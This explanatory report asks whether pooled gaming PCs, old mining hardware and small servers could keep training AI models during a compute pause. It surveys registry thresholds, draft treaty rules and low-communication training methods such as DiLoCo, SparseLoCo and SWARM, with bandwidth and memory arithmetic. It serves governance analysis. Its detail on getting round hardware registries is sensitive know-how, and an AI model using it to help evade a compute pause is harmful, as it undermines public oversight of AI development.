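# Pooling consumer GPUs, crypto mining fleets and idle hardware into AI training capacity

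## What a compute registry covers and what it leaves out

Compute is the processing work that goes into training or running an AI model, or the hardware that does it. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, and several proposals for slowing AI development in an emergency rely on controlling those chips. They usually start with a registry, an official record of where large clusters of AI hardware are and who controls them. In a crisis, the authorities would order whoever controls the registered clusters to leave them idle. The registry would not include gaming PCs, old cryptocurrency mining rigs or small servers, and people might link these over the internet to continue training. Training that continues during a pause, using hardware the pause does not cover, is called leakage.

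One proposal deliberately leaves the gap open. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on steering technology toward defense, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin favored legal liability as the main way to regulate AI. As a fallback if liability proved too weak, he suggested having the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to allow time to prepare. Registering hardware and verifying its location would be one way to do this. Buterin also sketched another, in which every industrial AI machine carries a trusted chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies sign a permission each week. Each signature would cover all devices, so nobody could keep a favored machine running without keeping the rest running too.

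Buterin spares consumer devices for political reasons. Settling for a 90–99% cut in compute means that no government has to put spy chips or kill switches into laptops, or force harsh measures on small countries. Buterin also counts the nuisance of the weekly check-in as a safeguard, because it would create pressure against extending the scheme to home computers. Buterin thinks the cut would still be worth making because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, but concedes that it is a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

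The 90% target assumes, without saying so, that industrial hardware makes up at least 90% of the world's compute. If home devices held a fifth of the total, shutting down every data center would still miss the target. Even if the share outside industrial sites is small, it could be large in absolute terms. Compute is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware whose peak AI speed equals that of one Nvidia H100 data-center chip. If the world had ten million of these, a number chosen only for illustration, one percent would be 100,000, which would be a very large cluster in one building. It is much less clear whether the same amount would be useful for training if it were scattered over a million homes.

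### Where the line falls

A compute registry needs a rule for what to include. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities with similar names. FLOP are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and their total measures how much work went into a training run. FLOP per second measures hardware speed. A registry could list clusters above a certain speed, or models whose training used more than a certain total of FLOP.

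US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) briefly required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to machines in a single data center, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 chips. The chip runs twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the order did not specify which to use. The single-data-center condition mattered more, because even on the 16-bit reading,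 a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring towns would not have had to report either cluster. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a far lower threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they wrote it, is a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted. The treaty would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/6,300 of the American threshold, or with more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Each government would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers, locations and connections, which it would update every 90 days.

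The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would start to monitor training runs, and two years to reach 10^24, where it would ban them. But a limit this low may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They describe their thresholds as guesses and allow that the limit might have to drop to 8.

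Under the draft treaty, chips count as one cluster if they stand together, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. By the last test, a thousand gaming PCs training one model over the internet are a covered cluster once their combined speed or memory passes the limit, so pooling them would break the treaty. But the register would contain none of those PCs, and for loose chips the draft obliges governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and spot new clusters. The draft is still a proposal, and its authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

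Thresholds on total training FLOP, by contrast, are law. Under the EU AI Act, developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and meet safety duties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as set out in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A proposed delay to other parts of the Act does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this essential because better algorithms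 keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) describes it as still the state's main law on frontier AI in mid-November 2026, although a Justice Department task force was targeting California's AI laws. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

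These thresholds count total FLOP wherever the chips are, so in principle they cover training on scattered hardware. But they rely on developers to report themselves, and they don't produce a list of machines that could be switched off. A government that wanted to carry out Buterin's pause in December 2026 would first have to build a registry of those machines.

### Why training has stayed in large buildings

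Any registry of large clusters relies on the fact that AI training has so far needed chips that sit close together.

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it produces for any input. Training starts with more or less random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the computer feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict every next token (a word or a piece of one), and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then calculates the gradient, a second list of the same length that gives, for each weight, which way and how strongly a small change would affect the error. The computer uses the gradient to slightly adjust each weight, then goes on to the next batch. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

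The cost is easy to estimate. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the gradient takes about four more. Total training FLOP is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

the standard formula, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes as C = 6ND. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, would finish in about nine days. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the formula means around 15.6 trillion tokens. The same sixteen chips would need 76 years.

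Developers divide the work of training a model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange data. In data parallelism, many replicas (full copies of the model) each process different text and compute their own gradients. They average those gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical. A model too big for one chip's memory also has to be split. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. The chips exchange both gradients and intermediate results at every step.

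The volume of data rules out an ordinary internet connection. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model fills 20 gigabytes. Rahman gives 400 gigabits per second or more as the standard connection in a modern data center, and 400 gigabits per second would transfer the gradient in 0.4 seconds. The average American home connection uploads at 57 megabits per second and would take 47 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, a home user would spend almost nine years on uploads alone. These are rough estimates, since real systems split up the exchange and can compress it, but the data center connection is about 7,000 times faster.

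Fast links work best over short distances, so developers put their chips in one building, where the same staff can also repair all of them. These buildings are hard to hide because they use so much power. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. A registry of large sites therefore used to cover nearly all serious training. That may no longer be true, because newer methods let replicas exchange data far less often.

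### The hardware outside, and who might pool it

A registry of large clusters would leave out consumer devices, crypto mining equipment, and the idle or small professional servers that universities and companies own. Consumer devices are the most numerous. They are mainly gaming PCs, which typically have a single graphics chip (GPU), limited memory and a home internet connection. Ethereum miners used GPUs, which can train models, until the network stopped needing them in 2022. Bitcoin machines cannot train models because their chips are built for one calculation, but the sites that house them have large power connections. The draft treaty permits two professional servers with eight H100s each, exactly 16 in total, but a third in the same building would put the owner over the limit.

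Buterin's exemption and the treaty's cover different hardware, because Buterin sorts hardware by type and Scher and colleagues sort it by size and connection. A room with 54 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each would exceed the treaty's memory limit, although each card is a consumer product. A lone eight-chip H100 server would ordinarily count as industrial hardware, but the treaty would leave it where it is. How much compute lies "outside" therefore depends on whose definition a government adopts.

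Who does the pooling also matters. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that policy discussions often conflate. In distributed training, one developer coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, using multiple data centers. In decentralized training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates the run. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on GPUs on different continents. When they wrote in 2025, no project had become fully decentralized, so in practice the term describes runs in which many independent owners supply the machines but a company or group still organizes them.

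Distributed and decentralized training share technical methods but face different obstacles, so evidence about one only partly applies to the other. A company that bought hundreds of small nodes (self-contained units of hardware, each below the registry's limit) for distributed training would need money and secrecy but no volunteers. A decentralized project needs little capital, but it has to persuade strangers to join, which is difficult to do quietly.

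Whether leakage could undo a pause on industrial compute comes down to six questions:

1. Does enough hardware exist outside the line, once broken, obsolete and unsuitable machines drop out of the count?
2. Can people link it, given home connections and small memories?
3. Will the owners contribute it, and keep contributing for the months that a large run takes?
4. What is it worth once pooled, measured as the centralized compute that would train an equally good model in the same time?
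5. Would anyone notice?
6. Would the resulting model matter, given what already existed when the pause began and what the pause was meant to prevent?

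## Experiments on training with infrequent communication

Home connections are even less practical for models much larger than 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works out the case of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Suppose every replica had a 60-megabit connection and exchanged its full gradient at every update, at 32 bits per number. Sending its own gradient and receiving the average would take each replica

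2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

and all 235,000 updates would take some 5,000 years. That counts only the transfers. Run backwards, the same arithmetic gives the largest model that replicas could synchronize within ten minutes, which has about 600 million parameters.

Researchers have found several ways to cut this figure. Replicas can exchange data less often, send fewer numbers, use fewer bits per number, or keep training while the data is in transit. Each method can make the model worse, so researchers have to measure both the traffic saved and the quality lost.

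### Letting replicas train alone

The oldest idea is local SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic step-by-step training procedure. Each replica takes a number of steps on its own data, then all replicas average their weights and continue from the average. According to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), McMahan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 to train models on phones without collecting users' data, and Stich later studied it as a way to reduce communication. In a large test on image classifiers, quality had suffered with 16 or more replicas.

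DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is Google DeepMind's version for language models. One round goes as follows:

1. Every replica copies the current shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. These are the inner steps, and they use AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which adapts the step size for each weight. Replica i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
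3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ, is the pseudo-gradient. It summarizes H steps of learning in a list as long as a single gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients. This is the only time they communicate.
5. An outer step uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In symbols, with k replicas:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

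Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

Here m is the momentum, which carries over updates from earlier rounds, with older ones counting less. It keeps the weights moving in directions that are consistent from round to round. The 2023 experiments used β = 0.9 and a step size α of 0.7. With β = 0 and α = 1, the last line reduces to the plain average of the replicas' weights, as in local SGD.

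For the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues first gave a model with 150 million parameters 24,000 steps of ordinary training, then trained eight replicas of it for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict, so lower is better. Conventional data parallelism with the same compute and number of steps reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A run that used the same compute in sequence, taking eight times as many steps, did better than both, at 14.72. DiLoCo finished in an eighth of the time that run took, but improved the model less per operation.

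Several smaller tests simulated a loosely connected network. When each replica had a 50% chance of failing to deliver its pseudo-gradient in any round, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Adding or removing replicas partway through training made little difference as long as the total compute stayed the same. Increasing H from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Going from 16 replicas to 64 quadrupled the compute but did not improve perplexity (14.91 with 16, 14.96 with 64).

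If H = 500 worked equally well for DeepSeek-V3, the transfers would take about ten years instead of 5,000, which is still far too long. The experiments also only went up to 400 million parameters.

### Sending fewer and shorter numbers

Compressing the pseudo-gradient reduces communication further. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. With two bits, for example, the sender sorts the numbers into four bins and transmits a bin label for each number, plus a short table of the average value in each bin. Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. Usually the replica sends only the k largest ("top-k"), and the receivers treat the rest as zero.

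If replicas sent only the largest changes, small but persistent ones would never get through. With error feedback, each replica keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Suppose a weight needs a change of 0.2 in every round, the replica sends only changes above 0.5, and the stored remainder fades by 5% per round. The replica holds 0.2 after the first round, 0.39 after the second and 0.57 after the third, when it sends the change.

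Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of this with DiLoCo's long rounds in a method they call SparseLoCo. Each replica computes

aᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ′ = aᵢ − sᵢ

where eᵢ is the stored remainder, Q is the quantizer and sᵢ is the message. The shared weights then move against the average of the messages. SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues show that the remainder does much the same job, since it too carries information over from earlier rounds. The job matters: in their tests, removing momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. (Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.)

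The replica picks the largest values separately within each block of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. If it sends 64 values per block, each needs 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position, which is enough to number 4,096 places. The message for a block is therefore 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Against 16-bit numbers, which many systems use, the ratio is 73. A more efficient encoding stores each position in 6 to 9 bits instead of 12, so the first ratio could rise to around 200. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which covers a much larger model trained over the internet, describes the same method with the same block size.

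Sarfi and colleagues compared methods on models with 512 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens by eight replicas. The totals below are the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Values sent | Exchanges | Size of each | Total sent per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 100% | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
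| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

DeMo, from the decentralized-training company Nous Research, has replicas communicate at every step, unlike DiLoCo, but send very little each time. They apply a cosine transform (the kind JPEG uses to compress images) to blocks of their accumulated updates, send the largest components, and save the rest for later. In this comparison, DeMo needed nearly nine times as much traffic as the better SparseLoCo run and still ended with a higher loss, though SparseLoCo's developers ran the test.

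Choosing the largest values was essential. When the replicas sent a random 3% instead of the top 3%, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98. Two-bit values worked as well as 32-bit ones, but one-bit values ruined the model.

Longer rounds produce more changes worth sending, so replicas need to send a larger share of the values each round. With 15 steps per round (H = 15), the lowest loss came from sending about 3% of the values. At H = 100 the best share was 25%, and at H = 250, in a run with twice the data, it was 50%. All three settings average about one value in every 400 to 500 per training step. Sending less than that is possible but makes the model worse.

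With H = 15 and 64 values per block, traffic falls by a factor of about 2,200 compared with exchanging 32-bit values at every step. At this setting, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.74, slightly better than DiLoCo and slightly worse than conventional training. The same factor would cut DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years of transfers to a little over two years. That estimate is optimistic for a large network because each participant in the live version of SparseLoCo downloads everyone else's messages, so the download grows with every replica that joins unless a server adds the messages up first.

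### Training while the data travel

DiLoCo sends little data on average, but every H steps each replica stops, uploads a pseudo-gradient for the whole model and waits for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads out this traffic by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanging each on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for instance, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, but in a 24-layer model, which has eight fragments, the largest burst of data is an eighth of DiLoCo's.

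The replicas also no longer wait for the average after sending a fragment. They keep training and blend it in when it arrives a few steps later. By then the average is slightly out of date, but a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Finally, the replicas send each value in 4 bits.

The researchers tested Streaming DiLoCo on models from 35 million to 4 billion parameters, mostly with only two replicas. The longest run trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with H = 100. It reached the same final loss as conventional training, 2.45, but exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. They estimate that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, conventional training would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75 hours. With an infinitely fast link, either would have taken 6.75 hours.

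In simulations of training with infrequent communication, the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time stayed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Conventional training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively. Bigger models need little extra bandwidth because computation grows faster than the amount of data to send. For a square matrix of width n, computation grows with n³ and the number of weights with n², so the chips take longer over each step and there is more time to send each weight.

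Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep in step, so one broken or slow machine holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each replica trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can proceed with a single replica's contribution, but it waits for more when it has time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text since their last update. A replica that drops out misses some rounds and catches up when it returns.

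One experiment tested how training with infrequent communication handles hardware failures, using a 5-billion-parameter model, a trillion tokens and eight replicas. It ran on the order of a thousand chips but simulated 1.2 million, each failing once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. Training with infrequent communication spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even though the conventional setup could also drop broken parts and continue. The finished models were about equally good. The model trained with infrequent communication averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.6% on image benchmarks, compared with 69.7% and 59.4% for the conventionally trained one.

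Another test mixed two generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added 10% random variation. The replicas never had to stop, and the model matched one from a run in which all replicas waited for the slowest. An 18% spread is small, however, compared with the spread in a network of gaming PCs of different ages.

The team also tested training with intermittent spare capacity. Four replicas worked throughout, and up to twelve more joined part of the time, as if those machines were free only at night. With all twelve extra replicas, training took 38% less time for the same total compute and about the same quality. Conventional training gained only 20% from the same extra machines.

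The most realistic test trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in different parts of the United States. It ran about as fast as with all the replicas in one data center. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), the links between regions carried 2–5 gigabits per second, and training ran more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The paper itself calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a conventional run across regions would reserve more bandwidth. The test also measured only speed, and its links were 35 to 90 times faster than the average American home upload.

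Slower hardware can tolerate a slower connection. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated two sites training a 5-billion-parameter model with 4-bit exchange. To stay busy 75% of the time, the sites needed 290 megabits per second if each step took one second, but only 60, about what a home connection offers, if each step took five. A home connection might therefore be fast enough for a home machine that could hold such a model.

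Four bits per value looks close to the minimum for this family of methods. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, while going to 2 raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2 bits, probably because its error feedback corrects rounding errors in later rounds.

### The price in quality

The most systematic measurements of lost quality come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas, and searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes each time. They used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, then trained those models with up to four replicas. H was 30, and every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the change in loss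 compared with conventional training.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets bigger, turning into a small gain with two replicas. Charles and colleagues take this as a sign that DiLoCo improves with scale. The trend is clear up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas the penalty hardly changes between 2.4 and 10 billion. This may be because the two largest models used predicted settings instead of settings found by a search, or the penalty may have a floor.

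In the 2023 experiment, going from one replica to eight improved the model, but every replica did a full set of steps, so eight replicas used eight times the compute of one. Charles and colleagues gave all runs the same amount of text, however many replicas shared it. This difference explains why their results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Their comparison is more useful for judging a pool of hardware because it isolates what is lost by dividing the work.

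Loss falls very slowly as compute increases, so making up even a 1% penalty takes substantial extra compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas gives a loss 1.1% higher than conventional training. By the study's fitted curve for conventional training, lowering the loss by that much would take a model about 12% larger, trained on 12% more text, which requires about a quarter more compute. Epoch AI uses the study's results to reach a higher figure, and estimates that going from one replica to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Figures for thousands of replicas are extrapolated from these few data points.

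Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results. From H = 5 upward, the loss rose with H, but less steeply for larger models, so large models can apparently go longer between exchanges. Long rounds alone still don't reduce the required bandwidth to household levels when the replicas are fast. In their simulation of a 10-billion-parameter model with 0.8-second steps, keeping the chips busy half the time took 105 gigabits per second with conventional training and 0.5 with H = 300, still about nine times the average American home upload speed.

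Newer results confirm that training with infrequent communication gets worse as replicas are added. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 32 replicas. At H = 50, conventional training reached a loss of 2.69. DiLoCo reached 2.81 with eight replicas and 2.93 with 32, while SparseLoCo at its best settings reached 2.78 and 2.88. Charles and colleagues found smaller penalties for models of similar size, perhaps because they tuned the batch size for every case and used shorter rounds. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, the gap was much smaller, with losses of 2.34 for conventional training, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.36 for SparseLoCo.

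Part of the reason is that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas point in almost unrelated directions, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues noticed. Averaging M pseudo-gradients of equal length therefore largely cancels them out, leaving an update only about 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long with 16 replicas. Averaging the lengths and directions separately restores the size of the step. For 16 replicas training a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%. Some of the penalty remained, since four replicas scored 55.9% and 36.8%. The team expects larger models and longer training to narrow the gap.

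The same team compared Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight replicas, with conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0% on text and 55.3% on images, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for conventional training. It scored slightly lower on images at all three sizes, though the paper describes the results as matching. More data seems to help. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo was behind conventional training after 26 billion tokens but ahead on both kinds of benchmark after 1.3 trillion.

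The largest model in these side-by-side comparisons has 10 billion parameters, and Charles and colleagues trained it with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The 5-billion-parameter model in the failure test used more compute, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on far more text. Llama 3.1-405B used over a thousand times as much as that. Covenant-72B is larger than the 5- and 10-billion-parameter models, but its quality penalty is unknown because it has no conventionally trained counterpart. Sarfi and colleagues explain that a second run on that scale would have cost too much.

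Most of these experiments also ran on data-center chips. Charles et al. and the Decoupled DiLoCo team used TPUs, and Sarfi et al. timed SparseLoCo on H100s. The experiments often simulated slow connections, but their replicas had the large amount of memory that training required. Training with AdamW requires storing three 32-bit numbers per parameter (the weight and two running averages), which take up 12 bytes. DiLoCo adds two more numbers per parameter for the outer step, although a machine can keep most of those in ordinary memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 120 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, five times what a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold.

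## Experiments on splitting a model across small GPUs

DiLoCo and its successors cut the traffic between nodes, but every node still has to train a full replica of the model. AdamW stores 12 bytes per parameter and the gradient takes another 4, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 128 gigabytes.

| Stored numbers | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 32 GB |
| Gradients | 32 GB |
| Two running averages | 64 GB |
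| Total | 128 GB |

Many gaming cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 and the newer RTX 5090 has 32. Training also needs memory for intermediate results. A PC can store the weights and gradients in 16 bits and move everything else to its ordinary memory, but the weights and gradients would still fill a 5090.

The alternative is to give each node only some of the model's layers. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, which develops training over the internet, pointed out in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 16 bytes per parameter, training that layer takes about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card, while training the whole model would take 1,120 gigabytes.

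### Passing work down a chain of machines

Pipeline parallelism over the internet goes as follows:

1. The first node turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. It runs its layers and sends the resulting vectors, the activations, to a node that holds the next layers.
2. Each later node does the same. The last one predicts the next tokens and calculates the loss.
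3. The last node then works out how small changes in the activations it received would affect the loss, and sends these activation gradients back up the chain.
4. Each earlier node uses them to calculate the gradients of its own weights, and passes activation gradients to the node before it.
5. After enough text, every node adjusts its weights. If several nodes hold the same layers, they also have to average, as in data parallelism.

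Many batches travel through the chain at once, so that nodes don't sit idle while one batch makes the round trip.

Splitting a model across small GPUs is difficult because the activations sent between machines are large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin works through the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of about 4,000 and sequences of about 4,000 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one sequence take up 67 megabytes, which take about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, does the computing in less than a tenth of a second. With one layer per machine, a forward pass would take nearly three minutes.

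### Why wide models lose less to slow links

As with data parallelism, the balance improves as models get wider. Suppose a node runs one layer of width d on T tokens. A typical layer has about 12d² weights, and each costs two operations per token, while the output is one vector of d numbers per token:

computation = 2 × 12d² × T = 24Td²

data passed on = Td

computation ÷ data = 24d

Doubling a layer's width quadruples the computation but only doubles the data, so the node does twice as much work for each number it sends. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). The name comes from a simplified version in which the number of tokens grows with the width n, so computation grows with n³ and data with n². Putting several layers on one node also increases the work done per number sent, because only the last layer's output leaves the machine.

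The experiment used V100s, an older data-center GPU, with one layer per machine and links of 500 megabits per second. The table gives the share of time the GPUs spent computing, with and without a network delay typical of machines on different continents.

| Model width | No delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

But the models slowed least by slow links are also the hardest to fit on gaming cards, because the memory a layer needs also grows with d². At 16 bytes per parameter, a layer 4,096 wide takes 3.2 gigabytes and one 12,288 wide takes 29 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte card. To fit layers that wide into a conventional pipeline, Ryabinin and colleagues had to move the optimizer state into main memory.

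A fixed chain also stops when any node leaves. SWARM therefore assigns several nodes to each stage (a group of consecutive layers) and picks one per stage for every batch, choosing faster nodes more often. If a node doesn't respond, the batch goes to another with the same layers. Nodes can also move from an underused stage to an overloaded one after downloading its weights. In a simulation based on 32 hours of cloud GPUs joining and leaving, moving nodes every five minutes kept throughput at 96% of the best possible, compared with 83% without moves. In the last hour, throughput was 89% of the best possible with moves and 45% without.

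Ryabinin and colleagues also trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, low-power cloud GPUs that the provider could withdraw at any time. It learned about as well as a conventionally trained copy on 128 much faster A100s. The design suited slow links unusually well, though, because the model applied each of three layers 16 times. It needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but had only 1 billion parameters to synchronize. In a throughput test with this design, the T4s reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network. With an ordinary model they reached 46%, even though the nodes compressed their activations to 8 bits.

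### Confining the signals to a subspace

Much stronger compression works for data parallelism, but the same methods work poorly for pipelines. With error feedback, a replica can send in the next round what it left out of this one. A pipeline can't correct errors this way, because the next layer uses the damaged activations immediately and passes on a result with a larger error. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers if the weights and activations are large enough. When they used standard methods to shrink the activations of an eight-layer model about 100-fold, training failed to converge.

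Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis developed a method that changes the model so that there is less to send. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running vector for each token, so the vector at any point is its starting value plus everything the layers have added. The method forces all these additions into one small subspace that every node knows, so they can be sent using fewer numbers. Similarly, a point on a tabletop has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough for someone who knows where the table is.

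Let X be the activations, and F the fixed part of the starting vectors, which each node can look up from the tokens and their positions. U is a matrix with d rows and k columns that defines the subspace. The sender transmits C, and the receiver rebuilds X:

C = (X − F)U

X = CUᵀ + F

With d = 4,096 and k = 40, the GPUs send 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The activation gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back. This loses no information, because X − F has no component outside the subspace. The restriction could still make the model worse by limiting what its layers can add, and only experiments can show whether it does. Ramasinghe and colleagues expected little harm because the restricted matrices drift toward a small subspace even in ordinary AdamW training. They also let the shared subspace shift slightly every 500 steps.

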